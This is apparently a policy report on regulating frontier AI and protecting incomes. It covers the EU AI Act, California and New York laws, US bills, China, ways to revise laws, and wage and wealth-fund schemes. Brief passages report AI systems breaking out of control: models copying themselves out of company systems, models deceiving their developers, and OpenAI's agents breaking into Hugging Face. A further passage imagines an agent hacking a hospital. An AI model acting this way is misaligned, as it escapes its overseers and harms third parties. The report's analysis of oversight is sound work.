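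But a voluntary scheme can also take away the pressure for a law. Congress never made the NIH's DNA guidelines compulsory, for example, but that turned out well because the danger was small. After the accord, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, JD Vance, prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

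Congress could pass a short law now that makes embedded evaluators compulsory in, say, 18 months, and leave the details to a regulator who would study the trial at Anthropic. Companies would then have to accept evaluators from the set date, even if they no longer wanted them.

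## Laws in force, bills, and how they are revised

A law that leaves its details for later needs a way to fill them in and to correct them when the technology changes. The European Union has been trying to do both with its AI Act since 2021.

### How the EU's AI Act changed

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. Most other uses would have faced few rules or none.

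This design did not fit a model that can rank job applicants, write poems and look for flaws in software well. EU governments started working on the gap in 2022, but the text they agreed on in December, six days after ChatGPT came out, mostly left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems. The EU then "scrambled to modify its AI Act", as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts it, and within about a year negotiators had agreed on a new chapter about general-purpose models.

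Under that chapter, every developer of such a model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models also have to test them, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and to order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

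People who want to wait for evidence can fairly cite the 2021 draft, since professional drafters with plenty of time missed the kind of system that turned out to matter most. But the draft also helped, because negotiators could add a chapter to a bill that already had definitions, fines and a plan for enforcement. Much of what the drafters wrote about enforcement survived, even though their picture of how people would use AI quickly went out of date. The Act took more than three years to pass, so a law started from nothing in December 2022 might not have been ready until 2026.

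The EU was also lucky that ChatGPT came out before the AI Act was finished. If it had come out in 2025, the law would have had no chapter covering it.

#### Filling in the details

Some parts of the chapter are deliberately vague. For example, developers have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the chapter doesn't say how many days that allows. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model that copies itself out of the company's systems) and ten days for a death.

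Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a fairly simple way to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power that legislators have given it. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. This arrangement is sensible because the threshold will become outdated, but it doesn't let the Commission add new duties. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the market, so it mostly leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research. Legislators would have to change the law to cover them.

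#### The 2026 delay

The high-risk duties, which date from the original 2021 plan, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to meet them by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies were behind schedule. In 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause.

The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The first of those dates is more than six and a half years after the Commission's first draft.

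It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the missing standards and how much to lobbying. Enforcing duties that nobody knows how to meet would be unfair, but companies had little reason to hurry the standards along. The same package also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban took effect this month. So when legislators reopen a law, they may strengthen one part and weaken another.

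### California and New York

Lawmakers in several places now broadly agree that frontier AI developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must also publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessment results, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. The developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

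The law protects employees who report dangers. It also requires developers to send summaries to the state describing the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers from January 2027, and repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million.

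Neither state sets a minimum level of safety. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it and stay within the law. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits it.

The definitions are already becoming outdated. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so a lawyer could argue that the break-in wasn't a reportable loss of control. California's compute threshold also excludes several of Anthropic's leading models from 2026, so the company could release them without the report the law requires for frontier models.

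California's Department of Technology must consider every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the main definitions need updating. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. New York's office can write regulations to carry out the law, but the law's threshold is also in the statute.

### Three bills in Congress

The current federal bills grew out of work done in the summer of 2026. That June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a research group on AI law, compared its transparency section to the two state laws. The draft also included a new system of outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reads the draft as allowing penalties of up to $1 million a day.

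On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier AI in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a blog post from that week, praised them for getting from draft to bill in seven weeks. Passing a bill takes longer, and by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

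*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills now proposed on frontier AI. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

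| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval for advanced models | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Limits on capability growth | None | None | The regulator may require them |
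| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

The row on state laws reflects a change to the FRONTIER Act, which in July would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reports for frontier developers. In September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with members from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed and to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. All three bills now meet the first demand, but the revised FRONTIER Act doesn't meet the second.

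#### Private or government evaluators

Under two of the bills, licensed private organisations would do most of the checking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that these organisations would compete for business and build up track records, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent evaluator. The Commerce Department could take away the licence of any organisation that did biased or shoddy work.

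Developers would still have the same reason to pick a lenient evaluator as under the White House Accord, so the main safeguard against leniency would have to be the threat of losing a licence. The July FRONTIER bill also required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check the evaluators' independence every year.

The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by sending government staff into the companies to test models before release or internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier blueprint for AI law, gives another reason to prefer government evaluators. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so one government team could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors that doesn't exist yet.

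A rule that models must pass an evaluation depends on the people who run the evaluations. If CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had enough staff for four thorough evaluations a year and companies released 12 frontier models, it would have to skip eight, rush all of them, or delay the releases. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* (2026) criticizes the July bill for giving a new office a set of 180-day deadlines but creating the office in a single line.

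#### Liability and growth limits

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that hurt third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while looking for information, the hospital could sue the developer even if nobody told the agent to break in. With liability, Congress doesn't need to predict what a model will do. But liability applies only after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth.

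The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act deals with the pace of AI development. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they put into developing frontier models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and they call the act the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly.

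Congress would give CAISI a power without saying how to use it. That is reasonable when nobody knows the right speed limit, but CAISI could set the limit so high that it never affected anyone.

#### When the rules would start

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed. Most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, which would be quick, those measures would start in December 2028. Legg forecasts a 50% chance of minimal AGI by that year.

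None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every unfinished bill lapses with it. Democrats will then control both houses, so the sponsors have good reason to reintroduce them. They will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### China

China has moved faster than the EU by regulating one kind of AI at a time. Its regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect that August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT came out. They called the rules "interim", which made it easy to promise improvements later.

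The final rules were weaker than the draft. In April, regulators wanted chatbots to produce only true and accurate content, which no chatbot could do. By July, they asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempted systems that aren't offered to the public. Both changes may have been sensible, but no legislature voted on them. The exemption leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research, and the EU's Act mostly leaves them out too.

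China has been discussing a broader AI law for years. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported.

That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

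The *Qiushi* essay has no legal force, and Chinese AI rules have so far dealt with political content at least as much as safety. But officials read *Qiushi* to learn which opinions are acceptable, so the essay may make it easier for them to propose rules against losing control of AI. The essay also slightly weakens the argument that China would never agree to slow down because its leaders don't take the danger seriously.

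### Ways to keep a law up to date

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verifiers, supported the July FRONTIER bill in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he said. Few people would disagree, but every way of making a law easier to improve also makes it easier to weaken.

#### Expiry dates

The transparency and audit sections of the June draft would have lapsed after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An expiry date is a good defence against a bad rule that nobody gets round to repealing. Companies may also oppose the bill less strongly because they know the rules are set to expire.

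But a legislature can let a good rule expire by not acting. The same June draft would have renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also has an expiry date. That law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 while Congress argued over government funding, although few members wanted to end it.

Suppose Congress has a 70% chance of renewing an AI law every three years. The law's chance of surviving three renewals is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Opponents only have to block one renewal, which is much easier than winning a vote to repeal the law. An expiry date therefore suits a rule that could lapse for a few months with little harm, such as a reporting format, but not the power to halt a dangerous model.

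#### Scheduled reviews

A rule stays in force during a review. The European Commission must review the AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and carry out larger reviews every few years. California will review its definitions annually.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by using a review to write the permanent law. Under their bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems, and Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days, with options including licensing and a new agency. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the senators for even considering nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

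Legislators can ignore a review's recommendations. One remedy is to make the recommended updates to the law take effect automatically unless the legislature votes against them within, say, 90 days. Companies would probably then lobby the reviewers harder, since the review would matter more.

#### Delegated powers

Legislators can let an agency change parts of a law on its own. The June draft would have let the Commerce Secretary update key definitions and set minimum standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). This is how the NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines within three years.

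Agencies act faster than legislatures and can hire specialists, but those specialists often come from the companies they regulate and may hope to go back. This is one way regulatory capture happens, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. An agency can also weaken a rule with a technical change that almost nobody reads. For example, if the Commerce Department could raise a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, changing that one digit might release most developers from their duties.

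A legislature could make it easier to tighten rules than to loosen them. For example, the agency could lower a threshold immediately but would have to publish its reasons and wait six months before raising one. This makes sense where a missed danger could be irreversible. But overly strict rules would also last longer, which will bother anyone who expects the early rules to be too strict, as the DNA guidelines were.

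Since 2022 the US Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic importance. A regulator that tried to slow the whole AI industry under a vaguely worded law would probably lose in court, so it helps that the SAFE AI Act explicitly mentions bounds on capability growth.

#### Technical standards

Legislators can write a duty, such as keeping a model secure, and leave standards bodies to work out what it requires. Most people rely on standards like these for electrical safety without having read them. Engineers know far more about the technical requirements than legislators do, and can revise a standard without a vote.

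In the EU, the standards weren't ready when they were needed to apply the law. Standards work is also slow and unpaid, so large companies can send more people to the meetings than universities or campaign groups can. A standard normally records methods that already work. Nobody has a proven way to test whether a superintelligence is under control, so a standards body would have no method to record.

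#### Broad principles

Britain's main workplace safety law, passed in 1974, requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators have since applied those words to dangers unknown in 1974. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep the risk of catastrophe as low as reasonably practicable, and that requirement would still make sense for a superintelligence.

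Such a law leaves the hard question to whoever applies it. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this complaint about the liability part of the blueprint it reviewed, which was a single principle that someone would have to turn into a workable standard. A principle can also weaken without any change to its wording if a new regulator decides that very little is practicable. It would be hard for companies to know what the law requires and for prosecutors to prove a violation.

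The White House has gone further in this direction than any legislature. In autumn 2026 it began running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, under an unpublished framework. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Officials can revise unpublished rules quickly, but outsiders can't check whether they have relaxed the rules to favor someone. Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect put this system into law.

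#### Companies that write their own rules

Each of these tools relies on people who know how frontier AI works, most of whom work for frontier developers. Anthropic circulated its own draft AI bill among lawmakers, and Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that passing it could delay stronger rules for years.

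The following month Amodei called for speed limits and compulsory evaluators. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have different aims for an essay than for a bill. The cheapest protection is for legislators to hire enough experts of their own to work out which is true.

### If capability jumps within months

OpenAI went from its first model rated High for hacking to one it couldn't rule out as Critical in about six months. Most ways of making or changing a rule take longer.

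| Change | How long it took or would take |
|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 months after ChatGPT came out |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act | 18 months after it passed |
| China's interim rules on generative AI | 8½ months after ChatGPT came out |
| The EU's Digital Omnibus | 8 months after the Commission proposed it |
| Rules under the July FRONTIER bill | 180 days after it passed |
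| An EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months for objections, plus the time to write it |
| Emergency order under the SAFE AI Act | Possibly days |

Governments can sometimes move faster through executive action than through legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration has given frontier developers until 31 December, three months after the signing of the White House Accord, to hire outside safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months. However, the next president could drop the accord much more easily than a law.

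Only the emergency order is clearly fast enough, and the power to issue it must already be in law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The July FRONTIER bill had a similar power that also covered models a company used only internally.

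The SAFE AI Act's timetable is flawed because the Commerce Secretary would get the power to halt a dangerous model up to a year and a half before government evaluators were in place to identify one. Until then, the government would depend on state incident reports, whistleblowers, and whatever companies chose to tell it. Congress could fix this by starting with a team of just 30 evaluators, six in each of five companies, who could begin work long before the detailed standards were ready.

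A power this strong is also easy to abuse. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee, so a president could use a halt to punish a company for criticising him, or threaten a halt to get a favour. A national law could borrow the MIRI treaty's 30-day limit on emergency changes and require a judge's approval for anything longer. That would give the government enough time to stop a dangerous model, but not enough to ruin its developer.

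Thirty days might not be enough to make the model safe. OpenAI took almost that long with Astra, and a regulator seeing a model for the first time would probably need longer. The regulator could save time by agreeing in advance with each developer on the conditions for restarting a halted model, and by rehearsing the halt.

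## Protecting incomes when the effect on jobs is unknown

A government can tie rules that protect incomes to wages and employment, which it already measures. Unlike all the bills in Congress, these rules don't depend on someone being able to judge what a model can do. A law that pays people more when unemployment rises by half a point works the same way regardless of when or whether superintelligence arrives.

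Delay also matters less when protecting incomes. A government that notices layoffs three months late can still send an unemployed accountant the money it owes her, though she may have missed some rent payments by then.

### OpenAI's economic proposals

Six of the proposals in OpenAI's April 2026 discussion paper concern people's incomes. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes each in about a line, and The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* gives more detail.

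| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What is vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Undecided | Every citizen | Where the money comes from, and how much people get |
| Taxes shifted towards capital | Wealthy investors and profitable companies | Public programmes, and firms that keep their workers | The rates, and what counts as automated labour |
| Benefits that expand automatically | Presumably taxpayers | Workers hit by disruption | The trigger and the amount |
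| Portable benefits | "Multiple sources" | People who change jobs or have several | Who the sources are, and what each one owes |
| Trials of a 32-hour week | Employers, with government incentives | Employees in the trials | The size of the incentive |
| Wider access to AI | Unspecified | Schools, workers, small businesses and poorer communities | Which models, and who covers the cost |

The tax proposal matters because American public programmes rely heavily on taxes on wages. Employers and workers together pay 12.4% of most wages into Social Security, the state pension scheme. If $100 moves from wages to profits, Social Security loses $12.40. The Treasury may collect up to $21 in corporate tax on the same $100, but none of it goes to pensioners unless Congress allocates it to them.

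*Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) quotes OpenAI's options, which include higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and perhaps a tax on automated labour. AI-driven returns and automated labour would be hard to define. For example, a spreadsheet does work that a bookkeeper used to do, but few people would want to tax it.

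Nicastro (2026) objects in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* that taxes on capital discourage investment. He cites research from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that links higher corporate taxes to less research spending and fewer patents. But taxes on wages discourage hiring. An American employer who pays a worker $50,000 owes another $3,825 in payroll tax, so an AI system that does the same job for $52,000 would be cheaper, although the worker would be cheaper without the tax. CFO Dive reported that OpenAI would pair higher taxes with incentives for companies to keep and retrain workers.

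Nicastro likes portable benefits, because Americans who get health insurance through an employer may be afraid to leave their jobs. OpenAI wants benefit accounts that belong to the worker. If someone had three part-time jobs, each employer might pay into the same account according to the hours worked, though OpenAI hasn't said how the contributions would be divided.

The shorter week is the most specific proposal. NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* quotes the proposal, which calls for trials that "hold output and service levels constant" without cutting pay. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 without losing output requires a 25% rise in output per hour. An older study of AI chatbots, described by United Nations University, found that they saved users about 2.8% of their working time, or a little over an hour a week. Today's AI agents can do much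 more than those chatbots, but a hospital ward still needs nurses at night, even if they finish their paperwork faster.

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* lists the groups OpenAI wants to have wider access to AI. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a paper for G20 ministers, warns that large institutions could increase their advantage if they alone can afford the most capable agents. So a "right to AI" that covered only a basic chatbot might not help a small firm compete. Access to AI also doesn't guarantee an income. If every freelance translator gets the same excellent AI, each can translate more, but the price of a translation will probably fall.

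### An automatic benefit, worked through

OpenAI suggests expanding benefits when public measures of disruption pass "pre-defined thresholds", according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. Congress wouldn't need to pass a new law each time, as Quartz explained. But OpenAI didn't name a threshold. A complete rule might look like this:

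> Everyone drawing unemployment benefits receives an extra $200 a week when the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The extra payment ends when the average falls to within 0.2 points of that low.

If the low was 4.0%, payments would start at 4.5% and end at 4.2%. With 3 million recipients, they would cost $600 million a week. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a similar trigger for payments to households.

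This rule can give a false alarm. Suppose 170 million people are working or looking for work, and 6.8 million of them, or 4%, have no job. Then 900,000 students and new immigrants start looking for work. Nobody has lost a job, but the rate reaches 4.5% and the payments begin. In summer 2024, American unemployment similarly crossed Sahm's line, partly because immigration had enlarged the workforce, and no recession followed. Such a false alarm wastes money, but it does little lasting harm and ends by itself if the newcomers find work.

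The rule can also miss a real loss. If AI takes over the work of a million office staff who earned $70,000 each, and they quickly find other jobs at $40,000, together they lose $30 billion a year. But unemployment hardly changes, so the rule triggers no payments.

Wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between someone's old and new pay, would apply in this case. If it covered half of the $30,000 gap, each worker would get $15,000 a year. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, is designing a broader "livelihood insurance" that would take effect when a whole occupation changes. The project is one of 14 announced in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), with results due in 2027.

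A trigger for a single occupation needs better data than governments have. The American unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which would include only around a hundred people from an occupation with 300,000 workers. If ten of them were out of work, that might just be chance. Tax records would show wages more clearly, but they arrive later. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) calls for more funding for statistical agencies and for AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their models.

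Workers should not have to prove that AI took their jobs. Searchlight wants help for everyone who is out of work, and argues that federal re-employment programmes since the New Deal have been too narrow. The United States once had a programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, but applicants had to show that trade had contributed to their layoffs. That is hard to show even when a factory moves to Mexico, and it would be harder for a copywriter whose clients gradually stop calling and who may never find out why.

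### Schemes that already expand in recessions

Several countries have benefits that grow when work is scarce. These benefits were designed mostly for temporary slumps, so permanent job losses from AI would strain them.

| Scheme | What sets it off | What expands | Problem if the jobs don't return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits, United States | High and rising unemployment in a state | 13 or 20 more weeks of benefit | Can stop while unemployment is still high |
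| Employment Insurance, Canada | The unemployment rate in a region | Easier to qualify, and more weeks of benefit | Regular benefits end after 45 weeks at most |
| Short-time work, Germany | An employer temporarily cuts hours | The state replaces 60% or 67% of lost net pay | Ties people to jobs that have gone |

Under one of the American triggers for extra weeks of unemployment benefits, a state's unemployment rate must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. If unemployment jumped to 8% and stayed there, the extra weeks would stop in the third year, because the rate would have been 8% in both previous years too. During the slow recovery from the 2008 recession, Congress had to let states compare their rate with any of the previous three years instead.

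The rule with the $200 payment has the opposite flaw, because it would keep paying as long as unemployment stayed high, which could be forever. OpenAI wants the extra help to be temporary, but reports differ on when it would end. The Decoder says it would end when things stabilise, while Quartz says it would wind down when the indicators recover. If unemployment settled at 9%, it would have stabilised but not recovered, so someone would have to decide which condition applied.

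Without an automatic rule, help depends on Congress. In 2020 it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, then let the payment lapse that July, as NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) recounts. Many people said the money discouraged work, and the debate over extending it grew heated. An automatic trigger would have prevented the lapse, but benefit offices would still have struggled with outdated computer systems that governments had neglected for decades.

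### What the job figures show so far

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But HRD America reported that hiring has stalled and that payrolls fell by 6,000 people that month.

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. The count could be too high, since a company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI. It could also be too low, because a company that uses AI instead of replacing people who retire doesn't announce a layoff. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the previous trend, though a laid-off marketing assistant can't easily become an electrician.

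Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. Corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

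The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) uses another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming and counts some of what self-employed people earn as pay for their work. The two percentages therefore can't be put on one trend line. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the Bureau's measure was 63.9% at the start of 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026.

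Most of that fall can't be due to today's AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large companies, all of which may still be contributing.

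Labour's share of national income can also fall while workers get richer. If national income rises from $100 to $104 and pay rises from $50 to $51, labour's share drops from 50% to about 49%. AI could cause this without replacing any workers, because companies are spending enormous sums on chips and chip-makers' profits count as capital income.

The fall of almost a full point between the first and second quarters of 2026 might be the start of a trend, but one quarter is too short to tell. The chatbot study found practically no effect on users' earnings or hours and ruled out average effects above 1%, but it predates today's agents. Following similar workers in companies that adopted AI at different times would provide better evidence. Tech Policy Press pointed out that nobody has solid data on who benefits from AI's productivity gains.

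This uncertainty is a bigger problem for some of OpenAI's proposals than for others. A government can pay a benefit tied to unemployment without knowing what caused the unemployment, but to collect a tax on "AI-driven returns", an inspector would have to work out how much of a supermarket's profit came from AI.

### A public stake in AI companies

The wealth fund is OpenAI's most ambitious idea. It would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI didn't specify how to finance the fund, but Gardels notes that Altman has separately suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax, the fund would own about 22% of it after ten years and half of it after about 27.

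*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, worth $7 trillion. President Trump is also open to partial public ownership, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a $7 trillion fund paid out 4% a year, each of 340 million Americans would get about $820 a year. Most people would be glad to have that money, but it wouldn't replace a salary.

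Futurism complains that such a fund would "hitch the public's wellbeing to the boom-and-bust cycles of the tech industry". If AI shares fell by 80%, the payment would drop to about $165.

Supporters can answer that the fund works like insurance. If AI replaced a large part of the workforce, AI companies would probably be worth far more, and a fivefold rise in their value would bring the payment to about $4,100. If AI fell short of investors' expectations, the payment would shrink, but most people would still have their jobs. The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers while competition from cheap open models eliminated AI companies' profits. The gains would then go to customers as lower prices, which would be little help to someone with no income. Holding shares in many industries would make the payments steadier but weaken the insurance, because fewer of the shares would rise when AI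 replaced workers.

Nicastro thinks governments manage money badly and points to $1.48 trillion of debt in state and local pension plans. Those plans got into debt partly by promising fixed pensions. A fund that pays out only a share of what it has can't run up that kind of debt, although it could still invest foolishly.

I find the political risk more worrying than the financial one.

A government that owns half of the AI companies loses money when it regulates them. If the Commerce Secretary halted a dangerous model, every voter's payment might fall. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Congress could reduce the government's conflict of interest by giving the fund non-voting shares and independent managers,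 but voters would still notice a smaller payment.

Sanders cites the funds in Norway and Alaska as precedents. Cameron replies that AI companies are very different from the industries behind those funds. Oil can't move abroad, for instance, but an AI company can move some of its business or lose its lead to a rival. Norway also invests its oil money abroad, so that its savings don't depend on the same economy as its wages.

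### Money and bargaining power

Altman told Axios about a senior Republican who worried that capital would have "way too much leverage" over labour. A yearly dividend doesn't restore labour's leverage. Workers can strike, but people who live on a dividend have no work to withhold, so they can only vote and hope that the government keeps paying.

A government can cut a public dividend when it needs the money. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap. Alaskans had jobs and other income to fall back on, but many people might not in a country where AI did most of the work.

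One reply is that money gives people some bargaining power. Someone who gets $10,000 a year from a fund can turn down a bad job for longer, though $820 wouldn't buy much time. A constitution could also protect the payments from an ordinary budget vote.

OpenAI's other answer is to give workers formal input into how their employers use AI. The Decoder reports that they might help choose which dangerous or repetitive tasks AI should take over first. But an employer can ignore that input. A union contract that required the union's consent before AI replaced anyone would give workers real power, as long as the employer still needed some of them. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses agency separately from welfare when comparing 11 economic policies, which makes sense because a policy can raise people's incomes without giving them a say.

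### People in other countries

An American fund would pay Americans, so a call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to a model trained in San Francisco and get nothing from its profits. In its paper, OpenAI concentrates on the United States, although it says the solutions "must ultimately be global".

Other countries could set up their own funds. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, where he is a member of Parliament. A country without large AI companies can buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway does, but a poor country has little money to invest. It could instead tax AI services sold within its borders. That would raise some revenue, as long as the companies didn't respond by raising prices or leaving.

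Rich countries could also share their payments with people in poorer ones. If Americans gave away a tenth of the payments from a $7 trillion fund, each would give up about $82 a year, and the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day would get about $35 each. For some of them that would be at least two weeks' income, but it wouldn't make up for a lost career, and American voters might not agree to share the money.

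Work on protecting incomes has so far been mostly research. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* promises to fund studies of how AI can help people in low- and middle-income countries. Windfall Trust, another group with an OpenAI grant, is setting up an international working group on economic preparedness. Neither has a way to move money from the countries where AI companies make their profits to those where people lose their jobs.
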